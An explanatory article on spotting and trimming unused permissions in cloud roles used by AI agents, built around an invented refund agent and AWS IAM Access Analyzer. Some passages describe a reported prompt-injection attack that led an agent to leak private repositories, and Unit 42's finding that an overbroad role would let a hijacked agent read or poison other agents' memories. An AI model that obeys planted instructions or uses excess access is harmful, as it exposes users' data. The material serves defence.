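# Finding and Removing Unused Permissions in AI Agent Roles

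## What is an unused permission in an AI agent's role?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, such as by looking up a record, sending an email or changing a file. Many agents run on a cloud platform, where a provider such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud or Microsoft rents out computing and storage. The agent works there under a role, which is an identity that a program takes on and that carries permissions. Each permission is the right to perform one action, such as reading a table, on one resource or a set of them. An unused permission is one that the role holds but, according to the provider's records, has not used over some period, often the last 90 days.

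Access analysis looks for unused permissions by comparing what a role allows with what the agent has done under it, and flags the difference for removal. The results are easy to misread, because the agent may still need a permission that has no recorded use, and it may be able to work without some of the permissions it uses every day.

### One tool call, from the model to the cloud

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." An LLM is a large language model, and a tool is a program with a defined set of arguments.

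An invented example, a refund agent for an online shop, illustrates the loop. A customer writes that a lamp arrived broken and gives the order number. The shop's software passes the message to the model, along with descriptions of the available tools. The model outputs a structured block with the tool name `get_order` and the order number as its argument. This output does not itself look up the order. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The shop's own code reads the block, runs the lookup and returns the result to the model. The model may then output a request for another tool, and the loop continues until the model produces a final answer.

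The order is stored in a database table at AWS, so running `get_order` sends AWS a request. Identity and Access Management (IAM), the AWS system that controls access, allows or refuses the request. According to AWS's *How IAM works*, a request includes a principal (the identity that sends it, here the role), an action, a resource, and details such as the IP address and the time. For the lamp order, the action is `dynamodb:GetItem`, which reads one item from a table, and the resource is the orders table.

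The shop's code attaches temporary credentials to the request to show that it is acting under the role. The role's trust policy lists who may take on the role. The sample trust policy in AWS's *IAM Permissions for AgentCore Runtime* allows only Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, to do so, and only on behalf of the owner's account. According to AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM*, the credentials last from a few minutes to several hours, after which AWS stops recognising them. Expiry limits how long a stolen credential is useful, but it doesn't reduce the role's permissions, since the replacement credentials normally carry the same ones.

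IAM then evaluates the policies that apply. A policy is a written set of rules, and each rule allows or denies certain actions on certain resources, sometimes under conditions. The rules combine in a fixed way:

- If no rule applies, IAM refuses the request.
- A rule that allows the action on that resource overturns the refusal.
- A rule that denies the action, in any applicable policy, overrides every rule that allows it.
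- If the role has a permission boundary, which is a ceiling on what the role can do, the boundary must allow the action as well. The same goes for organisation-wide ceilings and for a session policy, which narrows one set of temporary credentials.

A resource can also have its own policy. Within a single account, that policy can grant access directly to a role's session, and the grant takes effect even if the permission boundary does not include the action (AWS, 2025). The role's own policies therefore do not always list everything the role may do.

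In the lamp case, a rule allows `dynamodb:GetItem` on the orders table and no rule denies it, so the database returns the order and the shop's code passes it to the model. Nothing in the request describes the customer's message or the model's reason for the lookup. IAM would also allow this request if the customer had hidden an instruction in the complaint and the model had followed it.

### Least privilege

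The standard rule for which permissions a role should have is least privilege, which means that programs and users should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Saltzer and Schroeder set it out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, as one of eight design principles for protecting stored information. Their main reason was that a program that goes wrong can do only the harm its privileges permit. They also argued that least privilege makes auditing easier, because when someone misuses a privilege, investigators need to examine only the few programs that hold it.

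Another of the eight principles is that a system should refuse access unless a rule grants it, which is how IAM works. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that a mistake in such a system tends to produce a refusal, which people notice quickly, whereas unwanted access can go unnoticed because it causes no trouble in normal use. They were writing about flaws in protection mechanisms, but the same difference applies to the permissions in a role. If the refund agent lacks permission to send email, someone will notice the same day, but its permission to delete the orders table could go unnoticed for years.

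An agent's "job" is harder to define than a payroll program's. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can reach. Summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools on that repository, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires writing. A fixed set of permissions large enough for every task the agent handles therefore often exceeds what any one task requires. In what follows, what a role "needs" has its usual meaning of what the role requires across all the tasks its owner intends it to handle.

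### Granted, used and needed

Three sets make the comparison exact:

- **G**, the granted permissions: everything the role may do.
- **U**, the used permissions: everything in G that the records show the role doing during the observation window, the period over which the analysis counts use.
- **N**, the needed permissions: everything the role's job requires.

An agent can also need a permission that its role does not grant. That gap causes failures that people notice, so it is simplest to assume that N lies inside G. Access analysis reports the unused permissions, G minus U, whereas least privilege requires removing the excess permissions, G minus N.

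The refund agent shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose its role grants 24 actions, each on a fixed resource. (The count leaves out the plumbing. AWS's sample policy for a role on AgentCore lists 19 actions before the agent touches any business data, for jobs such as writing logs and calling the model.) Over 90 days the agent uses 9 of the 24. Its job requires 11. Of the 9 it used, it needed 8. All of these figures are invented, and they fill a small table:

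| | Needed | Not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Used in 90 days** | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| **Not used in 90 days** | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| **Total** | 11 | 13 | 24 |

The 8 actions in the top left are the agent's daily work, such as reading an order, recording a refund and emailing the customer. The 12 at the bottom right are left over from when the agent was built, including creating and deleting database tables.

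The agent still needs 3 of the unused actions, which are for rare events. One reverses a refund that the agent paid to the wrong person, one reads archived orders for an old warranty claim, and one files a dispute with a delivery company. None of these events occurred in the 90 days.

The agent used only one action it did not need, `dynamodb:Scan`, which reads a whole table. A customer had forgotten an order number, and the model read every order in the shop to find it, although it could have searched by email address. Such unnecessary use is apparently common. Parkinson and colleagues cite a test of 11 agents across 544 scenarios in which 6 of the agents chose an over-privileged tool more than 30% of the time, when a less privileged one would have sufficed.

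Suppose the shop removes all 15 permissions that the analysis flags. Twelve of them were excess, so 80% of the removals were correct and only one of the 13 excess permissions remains. That is a good result by most standards, but the agent will fail the next time it has to reverse a mistaken refund, and it can still read the entire orders table.

Checking the records more carefully doesn't fix this, because they don't contain N. An administrator can work out G from the policies and U from the logs. But if the agent has never reversed a refund or deleted a table, the logs have no entry for either action and can't show which of those rights it needs. A wasteful scan of the orders table also leaves the same kind of record as a necessary lookup. Whether the agent needs an action depends on what its owner wants it to do and on events that may not have happened yet.

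Changing the window does not solve the problem either. An administrator can choose any period from 1 to 365 days (AWS, *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*). For a given end date, a longer window can only add to U, so the list of unused permissions can only shrink or stay the same. Some additions will come from the rare but necessary actions that a longer window is meant to catch, but others will come from one-off mistakes and experiments, so U can grow without getting closer to N.

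The providers' terms blur the distinction. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings* defines unused permissions as those a role did not use within the window, which is G minus U. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* uses "excess permissions" for those found by comparing a role's permissions with up to 90 days of use. Google also uses a machine-learning model to predict which unused permissions the holder is likely to need, partly from the permissions that other users have exercised together. Estimating N this way is reasonable, but the result is still a guess about one agent from other users' habits. In a blog post on role manager, a feature that creates roles automatically, AWS says its analyzer looks at how a role has been used and recommends a policy with "only the permissions the role needs". The analyzer has to infer those needs from past use, and for the refund agent that inference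 would be wrong about four of 24 actions.

### Why a dormant permission matters more for an agent

Suppose that before the shop had an agent, it handled refunds with an ordinary program whose role also included permission to delete the orders table. No line of the program deletes a table, so the program never uses that permission in normal operation. The unused permission is a real weakness, but it can cause harm only after another failure, either an intruder running new code or a developer adding the deletion by accident.

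An agent's model chooses which tool calls to make while the agent is running. Pirch and colleagues point out that the same written instructions from developers can lead to different tool calls depending on the context, the model and the task. Testing an agent therefore does not establish which calls it will make in later runs.

An agent's tools determine how much of its role the model can use. If every tool is narrow, the model can't use permissions the tools don't need. For example, `get_order` fetches one order whatever the model outputs, so the model can't use it to delete a table, even if the role allows that. Many agents have broader tools. Anthropic publishes ready-made definitions for tools that run shell commands, edit files and control a browser, and an agent that can run commands can do most of what a programmer at a keyboard can do.

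If the refund agent has one such tool, which runs short programs to work out partial refunds, the model can use all 24 actions the role allows, including the 15 it has never used. AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* warns that any code running inside the agent's virtual machine can obtain the role's credentials by calling a local address. It advises particular care with language models because they can generate arbitrary code. A program that the model writes to split a refund could also delete the orders table. No developer built a tool for that, but IAM would allow the request because the role has the permission.

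The model might misuse the permission by mistake, for example by deleting a table it took for a temporary one. It might also do so because of prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in text that the model reads. Parkinson and colleagues describe a reported attack of this kind on the GitHub set-up above, in which an instruction in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found. They note that a token limited to reading the one repository would have prevented the attack. A smaller role does not stop the model from following a planted instruction, but it limits the damage. A manipulated refund agent with a smaller role could still pay refunds to the wrong people, because paying refunds is its job, but it could not delete the orders table.

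## Why do agent roles gather permissions they do not use?

The refund agent's role held 13 permissions that its job did not require, and nobody at the shop would have chosen all 13 at once. Roles tend to reach that state through small grants, each of which solved an immediate problem. Removing a surplus permission lacks the urgency of adding a missing one, and whoever removes it takes the blame if the agent then fails. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* treats this growth as normal: "Agent roles accumulate permissions over time."

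### Deployment tools that write the role

Some roles start with permissions they don't need because a tool created them. Setting up a role by hand means writing a trust policy and choosing actions and resources, and a developer who only wants to see whether an agent works would rather skip those steps. A tool can create the role in one command, but it has to do so without information about what the agent will do, so it tends to allow whatever an agent might do.

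The best-documented case is the AgentCore starter toolkit, AWS's command-line program for deploying agents on AgentCore. According to AWS's *Runtime Permissions*, the toolkit creates a role automatically unless the developer names an existing one. *Cracks in the Bedrock*, published in April 2026, examines that role. It comes from Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, which sells cloud security products. The researchers deployed a test agent through the toolkit and read the role's policy. In several places the policy had an asterisk instead of a resource name, which matches every resource of that type in the account.

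| What the role allowed | How far it reached | What a hijacked agent could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing agent memory, which stores past conversations | Every agent's memory in the account | Read other agents' conversations with users, or plant false entries |
| Running code in code interpreters, which execute programs that a model writes | Every interpreter in the account | Act with an interpreter's own role, which might hold more permissions |
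| Downloading container images, which are packaged copies of software | Every image repository in the account | Copy the source code and internal files of other agents and unrelated software |
| Starting other agents | Every agent on AgentCore in the account | Set a more privileged agent to work |

The grants were more dangerous in combination, because reading a memory store requires its identifier and Unit 42 found that the role's other permissions were enough to discover it. An attacker who took over a minor agent could therefore reach the data of the most important agent in the same account. Unit 42 demonstrated this on a test agent and does not report any real attacks like it.

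Most of this excess lay in the resources the roles covered. An agent with a memory reads its own store every day, so it needs permission to read memory, but it doesn't need access to everyone else's store. A role can therefore be far too broad even if the agent uses every action it allows.

Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025, and AWS sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. AWS's security team said that the automatically created roles do not follow least privilege and "should never be used in a production system". AWS also added a warning to its documentation that the roles are for development and testing. Unit 42 describes no change to the roles, so the fix depends on developers reading the warning and writing a second role before launch.

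AWS now recommends a newer tool, the AgentCore CLI, for new projects. The sample role in AWS's current AgentCore documentation omits the permissions over other agents' memories, interpreters and runs, but it still lets an agent download images from every repository in the account's region. The toolkit's guide includes a version limited to the agent's repository and describes it as an improvement for production.

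Role manager, which AWS (2026) launched on 12 August, applies the same approach beyond agents. When a customer sets up a supported service in the AWS console, role manager creates the role. For code on AWS Lambda, a service that runs programs on demand and can host an agent's tools, it attaches the PowerUserAccess policy. This policy grants broad access to AWS services but excludes managing IAM, the organisation or account settings. AWS says it does this because it cannot know which services a customer's code will call.

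That reason explains only part of what role manager does. According to AWS's *Create roles automatically with role manager*, a template for a defined task grants only the actions the task needs. Yet AWS's *Overview of role templates* lists the broad template for five of the eight supported services. One of the five is EventBridge, even though AWS's launch post uses an EventBridge rule that sends events to a queue as its example of a task with permissions "already worked out". Role manager is off by default in most accounts, but it is on by default in accounts that customers open through what AWS calls its new experience.

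### Additions after an error

An agent whose role lacks a permission it needs fails with an access-denied error. The quick fix is to add the permission, and a broad grant saves the developer from having to fix the role again. For example, `s3:*` allows every action on S3, AWS's file storage service, so it also prevents errors from other missing S3 permissions. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries*, teams commonly make the mistake of widening a role in response to errors without asking whether the agent should have been attempting the action, and then never revoking the grant. AWS's *Agent identity and permission management* calls the result "steady privilege creep that no single review catches".

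An access error in an ordinary program usually means that the role lacks a permission the programmers intended it to have, but in an agent it may mean that the model made a bad choice. For example, the refund agent could have received its needless `dynamodb:Scan` permission after IAM denied the model's first attempt to read the whole orders table and a developer saw the error in the logs. The denial would have been correct, but the role would now allow whole-table reads and the records would show the agent making them. A search for unused permissions will not find a mistaken grant like this because the agent uses it.

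Asking a person to approve each added permission may not help much. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Many of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't show that the users were careless. Still, Parkinson and colleagues expect people to approve broad increases in authority when refusing would stop their work.

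A role can also widen because the agent's job has grown. In an example Microsoft gave in July 2026, a team gives its agent a broad "Reader" role, which can view resources but not change them, because that is quick and the agent seems to need only read access at first. Later the team wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write permission. Redesigning the role would mean working out which systems the agent has to repair, so the team grants broader access than it intended.

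The role in this example was already too broad before the second grant because it was chosen for being "quick". Microsoft calls the pattern common but names no organisation and gives no count, so the example shows how a role grows but not how often this happens.

### Leftovers from pilots and retired tools

Building an agent requires permissions that running it does not. The refund agent's developers had to create tables, fill them with made-up orders and then delete them, so the role was given permission to delete tables. If the team launches the agent under the role it used for testing, the live agent will also be able to delete tables.

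Microsoft says the fastest way to create long-term risk is to grant Owner or Admin roles to unblock a pilot and never reduce them. Its main explanation is that nobody has a reason to reopen the role once the workflow works. Microsoft adds that "Temporary access that lacks an expiry mechanism becomes permanent access in practice." Role manager has this weakness. AWS tells customers to turn it off and narrow its roles before production, but turning it off doesn't change existing roles, so someone has to remember to narrow them separately.

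Even teams that review a role's permissions may hesitate to remove unused ones. AWS points out that reviewers can't always tell whether a permission is unneeded or a colleague is keeping it for a feature due next month. Agents make this harder because their tools and instructions change too quickly for the yearly reviews that many companies designed for staff accounts.

Retired tools leave permissions behind because deleting a tool doesn't change the role's policy. The tool is part of the agent's code, while the permission it relied on is in the policy, often in another file and sometimes under another team's control. The developer who deletes the tool may also be unsure whether something else depends on the same permission. For example, `get_order` and three other tools might all need the right to read an item from the orders table.

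The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and MCP servers are programs that offer tools through it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, gives a common example in which a server's new features request more permissions, and developers leave those permissions in place when they retire the features. The catalogue does not measure how often this happens. AWS's guidance on MCP describes a similar drift, in which an agent starts with read-only access and gradually gains rights to write and delete across several services as developers add tools.

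### Borrowed and shared identities

An agent may also use an identity that someone built for another purpose. Coding assistants are the usual example. They run on a developer's computer and take their AWS credentials from it, so the developer decides which role the assistant uses. AWS says that without other controls, developers often choose their own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role.

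Those roles may have been sensible for their original holders. A developer's administrator role might include `s3:*` because the developer can recognise production data and decide what to delete. A coding assistant given the same role has the same right and can make thousands of requests in seconds. No one has added permissions to the role, but it now has more than its user needs, because the assistant's job requires only part of what the developer's job does.

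Sharing one role among several agents causes a different problem. The role has to cover everything that any of them needs. Suppose the shop adds a stock agent that needs 10 actions, 4 of which are among the 11 that the refund agent needs, and runs both under one role. Even a perfectly trimmed role must then grant 11 + 10 − 4 = 17 actions. The refund agent holds 6 that it does not need, and the stock agent holds 7. If both agents do all of their work during the observation window, the records will show the role using all 17, and the analysis will flag nothing. (Sharing also makes it hard to tell which agent did what.)

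Some role sharing is built into the platform. AgentCore Gateway, which connects agents to outside tools and services, uses a single role for each gateway. AWS advises limiting that role to what the gateway's targets "collectively" require. Like the 17-action role, the resulting role fits the group's needs but is broader than any single target requires.

### Unpredictable tool choice

AWS points out that a builder can't list the permissions an agent will use by reading its code, because the model chooses its tool calls while the agent is running. The obvious way to avoid failures is to grant every permission the agent's tools could need.

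The way roles work on AgentCore also encourages broad permissions. A developer chooses one execution role when setting up the agent, and its permissions apply to everything the agent does, so the agent has the permissions for its rarest task even during routine ones. AWS's runtime settings can't narrow the role for a single run. An agent's code can request narrower temporary credentials for each tool, but that takes extra work, and the agent runs without it.

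AWS starts from the same unpredictability but argues for smaller roles. It reasons that if no one can predict which permissions an agent will use, the builder has to assume it could use all of them. The builder should then consider how much damage the agent could do outside its intended use, and grant only permissions for which that damage would be tolerable. This reasoning is better for any permission that can destroy or expose data, because a refused request is easier to fix than a deleted table. The builder's instinct to be generous carries little risk for a harmless read that would keep the agent from stalling.

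### Measured rates of unused access

Companies that sell tools for reducing access publish many of the figures on unused access, and the largest of these studies covers people rather than agents. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026), a joint study with Cyera, found that 2.4 million workers used 4% of their 3.6 billion permissions in business applications over 90 days.

The 96% headline figure includes many people who never opened the application. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026) reports that in most applications only 4 in 100 workers took any action, and that those who did used 17% of their permissions. The 17% is more useful for comparison with an agent that runs daily. If 4% of workers were active and each used 17% of an equal share of permissions, overall use would be about 0.7%, so the 4% use implied by the headline must come from a different weighting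 of workers or applications.

Oso counted a permission as an action on a type of resource, so a worker who can read 1,000 documents and reads one has used the whole permission. Likewise, an agent with the starter toolkit's role would count as fully using its permission to read memory even if it read only its own. The 96% therefore doesn't measure how many of the available records workers opened. Oso measured that separately for sensitive data and found that workers opened 9% of the sensitive records available to them.

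The study also offers some evidence on how the excess builds up. More than 80% of access came through static profiles, fixed bundles of permissions that a company assigns to whole groups of staff. These profiles grow for the same reason as roles shared by many agents. Most organisations made about 5% of their users administrators, but in some the share was nearly 30%.

Oso sells controls for agent permissions and Cyera sells data security, so both gain if readers find the 96% figure alarming. Their sample came from companies that already invest in such tools. In Oso's *The 96% Blind Spot* (2026), chief executive Graham Neray concludes that the gap at the average company is "almost certainly worse". This is plausible, but the study did not test it. Both firms also warn that agents will inherit the unused 96%, but that follows only where a company runs its agents under employees' accounts.

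Data on cloud identities are more relevant to agent roles. Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* found that in 18% of organisations, AWS's AI services could assume roles with "critical or high" excessive permissions. Tenable sells cloud security software. Its figure counts organisations rather than permissions, and an AI service is not necessarily an agent.

Another Tenable figure is unclear. On one page, Tenable (2026) states that 52% of non-human identities, such as the roles that programs use, have critical excessive permissions, compared with 37% of human identities. But a Tenable marketing manager told Information Security Buzz that 52% of organisations have such identities, which is a much weaker claim. The figure is not safe to use until Tenable clarifies which version is correct. Neither Tenable's figures nor Oso's show what share of an agent role's permissions goes unused,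 so that share can still only be inferred from mechanisms and single cases.

### Starting broad or starting from nothing

Many developers deliberately grant broad permissions at first, mainly to save time. *Least Privilege in Practice* (2022), a developer's blog post last revised in July 2026, argues that building a role up from no permissions is usually impractical. The developer runs the program, is denied access, reads an error message that may not identify the missing permission, guesses and tries again.

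Writing a narrow role can take a lot of work. *Deployment roles*, from an AWS sample project, describes writing one for installing a coding agent's infrastructure. The developers first listed the required actions by reviewing the code. They then found 36 more in CloudTrail, AWS's log of requests, and needed seven rounds of deployment to get the policies right. The finished list fills three policies because AWS caps each one at 6,144 characters. A role for the running agent should be harder to specify in advance, because the agent chooses its own steps while installation follows fixed ones.

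AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* tells customers that they "might start with broad permissions" while exploring what a workload requires, and reduce them later. But AWS's guidance for agents recommends "starting with no permissions and adding only what is required for each specific task". The difference makes sense if an agent can use any of its permissions from its first run, because broad permissions are then dangerous even during the exploratory period.

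The developers are right about the drawbacks of starting with a narrow role, but their method depends entirely on narrowing the role later, and people skip that step when a pilot succeeds. Where the exploring happens matters more than how broad the first role is. In a separate test account with invented customers and orders, an agent with far too many permissions can do little harm, and the developers can use its requests to draft a narrower role. AWS similarly advises keeping role manager on in sandbox accounts and narrowing the roles before going live.

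Oso suggests starting agents in read-only mode and using their logs to decide what other permissions they need. This prevents deletions during the trial, but an agent that can read real customer records can still leak them. The trial also reveals little about which write permissions an agent will need. A read-only refund agent, for example, would never pay a refund, so its developers would learn nothing about the permissions required to pay one.

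## How does access analysis find permissions that were never used?

Access analysis finds a role's unused permissions by subtracting the permissions the role has used (U) from those it was granted (G). AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft all offer tools for this, but their results differ because the tools use different records, look back over different periods and propose different remedies.

### The subtraction

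The procedure has six steps:

1. Expand every wildcard in the role's policies into the single actions it matches. The full list is G, the granted permissions.
2. Collect the records of requests that came from the role.
3. Match each request to the permission it exercised.
4. Subtract those permissions from G.
5. Apply the observation window. A permission whose last use came before the window opened goes back on the list, and a permission that the role has held for less than the whole window comes off it.
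6. Issue a finding for each permission still on the list.

A request and the permission that allows it can have different names. For example, a program that lists S3 storage buckets sends a `ListBuckets` request, but the permission is `s3:ListAllMyBuckets`. The analysis therefore needs a table that links requests to permissions, in addition to the catalogue of actions it uses to expand wildcards.

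The subtraction and the window need only one date for each permission. Let T be the day of the analysis, w the length of the window in days, and L(p) the last day on which a request exercised permission p. The analysis reports p if:

- p is in G;
- the role has held p since day T − w or earlier; and
- L(p) is earlier than T − w, or no request has ever exercised p.

A finding can therefore concern a permission that the role has never used or one that it stopped using some time ago. Because the rule requires only last-use dates, a provider can run the analysis from a short table of them without storing years of detailed logs.

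### The refund agent's 15 findings

The refund agent's policies contain 18 entries. Seventeen of them name a single action, and one has a wildcard. The wildcard is in this rule for the orders table, which the shop keeps in DynamoDB, an AWS database service:

```json
{
  "Effect": "Allow",
  "Action": [
    "dynamodb:*Item",
    "dynamodb:Scan",
    "dynamodb:CreateTable",
    "dynamodb:UpdateTable",
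    "dynamodb:DeleteTable"
  ],
  "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:eu-west-1:111122223333:table/orders"
}
```

The asterisk stands for any run of characters, so `dynamodb:*Item` matches every DynamoDB action whose name ends in "Item". There are seven: `GetItem`, `BatchGetItem`, `PutItem`, `UpdateItem`, `DeleteItem`, `BatchWriteItem` and `ConditionCheckItem`. With the 17 single actions, the role grants 24 actions in total.

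Suppose the shop runs the analysis on 5 December with a 90-day window, which opens on 6 September. The agent looked up an order that morning, so `GetItem` comes off the list of unused permissions. It ran its needless search of the whole table on 19 October, so `Scan` comes off too. The developers last created a table under this role on 14 June, while they were still building the agent. That was before the window opened, so `CreateTable` stays on the list.

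Doing the same for all 24 actions gives this result:

| Service | Granted | Used | Unused actions | Findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB (orders) | 12 | 5 | `PutItem`, `DeleteItem`, `BatchWriteItem`, `ConditionCheckItem`, `CreateTable`, `UpdateTable`, `DeleteTable` | 7 |
| S3 (photos and archived orders) | 5 | 1 | `GetObject`, `DeleteObject`, `CreateBucket`, `DeleteBucket` | 4 |
| SQS (queue of refunds to pay) | 3 | 1 | `CreateQueue`, `DeleteQueue` | 2 |
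| SES (email) | 1 | 1 | None | 0 |
| Secrets Manager (payment password) | 1 | 1 | None | 0 |
| Step Functions (refund reversals) | 1 | 0 | `StartExecution` | 1 |
| Lambda (delivery disputes) | 1 | 0 | `InvokeFunction` | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **9** | | **15** |

The list includes three rarely used but necessary actions, `GetObject`, `StartExecution` and `InvokeFunction`, along with leftover permissions such as `DeleteTable`. The procedure doesn't distinguish between the two groups.

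A permission that the shop had added on 1 November would be missing from the table, even if the agent had never used it. The role would have held it for only 34 days, so the permission could not produce a finding before 30 January.

### How AWS runs the comparison

IAM Access Analyzer, a tool in AWS's access-control system, uses last-accessed records to find unused permissions. For each role, AWS stores the date and time of the latest attempt to use each service. It also stores the latest attempt at many individual management actions, which create, change or delete resources. New activity appears within four hours, and the service records cover at least 400 days. AWS started recording individual actions in S3 in April 2020, in Lambda, IAM and its virtual-machine service in April 2021, and in other services in May 2023.

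If AWS had only service-level records for the refund agent, it would report two unused services, Step Functions and Lambda, even though the agent needs its permissions for both. It would miss `DeleteTable`, because the agent reads orders every day and DynamoDB would therefore count as used. Action-level records do show that `DeleteTable` is unused, but they don't cover actions that read or write data, such as `PutItem`, so AWS's actual list for this role would have fewer than 15 entries.

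AWS also simplifies how it works out what a role may do. It looks only at the policies attached to the role itself, leaving out permission boundaries, organisation-wide ceilings and policies attached to resources. If the shop had set a boundary that blocks `DeleteTable`, the analyzer could still list `DeleteTable` as unused, although the role could not have used it. The list would also miss any permission that the role gets from a resource's own policy. This second error is worse because it leaves real access out of the review, while the first only takes up some of a reviewer's time.

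The analyzer reports three kinds of unused access:

- roles that nobody has used during the window;
- unused passwords and access keys that belong to IAM users, which are long-lived identities usually meant for people;
- unused permissions in roles and users that are otherwise active.

An abandoned pilot would normally produce an unused-role finding, and the shop could then delete the whole role. A working agent produces an unused-permissions finding. AWS groups all of a role's unused permissions into one finding, so the refund agent's 15 results would be listed together.

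The window is 90 days by default, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer updates*, the 2023 post that launched the feature. A longer window, up to the maximum of 365 days, delays the first results because AWS judges only permissions that have existed for the whole period. With a 365-day window, an agent that went live in June gets no unused-permission findings until the following June.

The analyzer keeps scanning after its first run. AWS's *Understand how IAM Access Analyzer findings work* explains that once a role or permission has gone unused for the set number of days, the next scan produces a new finding. The scans cover service roles, which AWS services assume to do a customer's work. An AgentCore agent's execution role is a service role. The scans skip service-linked roles, which AWS services own and define.

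### Leaving roles out of the analysis

Since November 2024, AWS has let customers exclude chosen accounts, roles and users from unused access analysis, an option it announced in *Customize scope of IAM Access Analyzer unused access analysis* (2024). For example, an organization may not want to be told that a role it reserves for emergencies is unused. Customers can select roles by tag, a label they attach to resources. Excluding roles and users also saves money, since AWS charges for each one it analyses.

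A tag excludes a whole role, so the shop could not use one to protect the refund agent's three rare permissions without also hiding the other 12. Customers can also archive a finding, which takes it off the active list, or write a rule that archives similar findings automatically. Archiving has a similar drawback because the finding covers all of the role's unused permissions.

Excluding every account in a group, such as a testing division, doesn't exclude accounts the group opens later, so the analyzer will still examine those. Changes to the list of excluded accounts may not take effect for up to two days, according to AWS's *Manage an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer*.

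### Recommended replacement policies

With only a list of unused actions, someone still has to rewrite the policy. In June 2024, AWS began including drafts of the rewritten policy in its findings at no extra charge. For each policy attached to the role, the analyzer recommends detaching it if the role has used none of its permissions, and drafts a smaller replacement if the role has used only some of them.

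AWS's *Refine unused access using IAM Access Analyzer recommendations* describes a test role with three policies. The role had never used the first, a read-only policy for Amazon Bedrock, AWS's service for AI models, so the analyzer recommended detaching it. The second policy gave read access to S3 through two wildcards, `s3:Get*` and `s3:List*`. The recommended replacement had 19 narrower entries, two of which still contained wildcards. The third policy allowed four Lambda actions under a condition on the caller's network address, and its recommended replacement kept the condition and two of the actions. The analyzer produced all the recommendations in about four seconds.

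The new S3 policy in this example probably includes actions the role never used, although AWS says it "contains only the used actions". It allows nearly every action for reading a stored object, including `s3:GetObjectTorrent`, an obscure way to download a file. AWS probably has no action-level record of reads from S3, so it keeps the actions it can't rule out. This is safer for a working program, but it leaves the role with broader permissions than AWS's description suggests.

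The drafts also keep the resources named in the original policy. In AWS's example, the old and new S3 policies both apply to every bucket. The AgentCore starter toolkit's role would therefore keep its asterisks, which give it access to every agent's memory.

With complete records, the draft for the refund agent would cut the rule shown earlier from 11 actions to four: `GetItem`, `BatchGetItem`, `UpdateItem` and the unneeded `Scan`. The analyzer changes nothing on its own, and AWS tells customers to review each draft before they use it.

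### The 2026 addition to Security Hub

Until 2026, a company had to set up an unused-access analyzer and pay for it. On 20 May, AWS (2026) added the same analysis to Security Hub, the console where security teams see threats and misconfigurations across a company's accounts. When a company turns on Security Hub for its organisation, AWS automatically creates an analyzer in each account. The findings are included in the Security Hub subscription.

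According to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub*, Security Hub uses a 90-day window that customers can't change and rechecks all active findings every 24 hours. If the refund agent reverses a payment tomorrow, `StartExecution` should drop out of the results automatically. If the shop removes only some of the unused permissions, Security Hub closes the finding and opens a new one for the rest. A company that wants a 180-day window can still run its own analyzer alongside the automatic one, at the usual price.

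AWS describes the evidence for unused permissions as last-accessed records in Access Analyzer's documentation and as activity data from the CloudTrail logs in Security Hub's. Both phrases probably describe the same records, because Security Hub gets its findings from Access Analyzer. AWS takes the last-accessed dates for individual actions from the management events that CloudTrail logs.

Security Hub can also show unused permissions beside a weakness in the software that holds them, which helps a team decide what to fix first. AWS lists the supported resources as virtual machines, Lambda functions, two container services and IAM users. This would cover an agent's tools that run on Lambda, but the list does not include agents on AgentCore.

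The console can also draft replacement policies, usually within 20 seconds. According to AWS's *Generating policy recommendations for unused access findings*, drafting fails for roles that a company creates through permission sets in IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for staff, because nobody can edit those roles' policies directly. A coding assistant that borrows such a role can therefore have a finding but no draft policy to fix it.

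### Unused access, generated policies and proofs of reach

Three quite different functions carry the name IAM Access Analyzer, and it is easy to take the output of one for that of another. The right to delete the orders table shows the difference:

| Function | Evidence | Result for the orders table |
|---|---|---|
| Unused-access analysis | A role's policies and its last-accessed records | The refund agent may delete the table and has not done so in 90 days |
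| Policy generation | CloudTrail logs | A draft policy for the refund agent that omits deletion, because the logs contain no attempt at it |
| External and internal access analysis | Policies alone | A list of everyone who could delete the table, whether or not they ever have |

Policy generation builds a policy from logged requests. According to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*, the customer chooses a period of up to 90 days, and the tool reads the CloudTrail logs and writes a policy template with the actions it finds. The tool can identify individual actions in more than 200 services, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation now extends coverage to over 200 AWS services* (2023). For other services, the template lists only the service, and the customer adds the actions.

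The replacement policy from an unused-access finding removes permissions from the existing policy but keeps the same resources and conditions. A generated policy leaves blanks for the resources, which prompts its author to name the one table or bucket the agent should reach. Policy generation is therefore more useful for reducing the kind of excess access the starter toolkit grants, if the author fills in the blanks narrowly.

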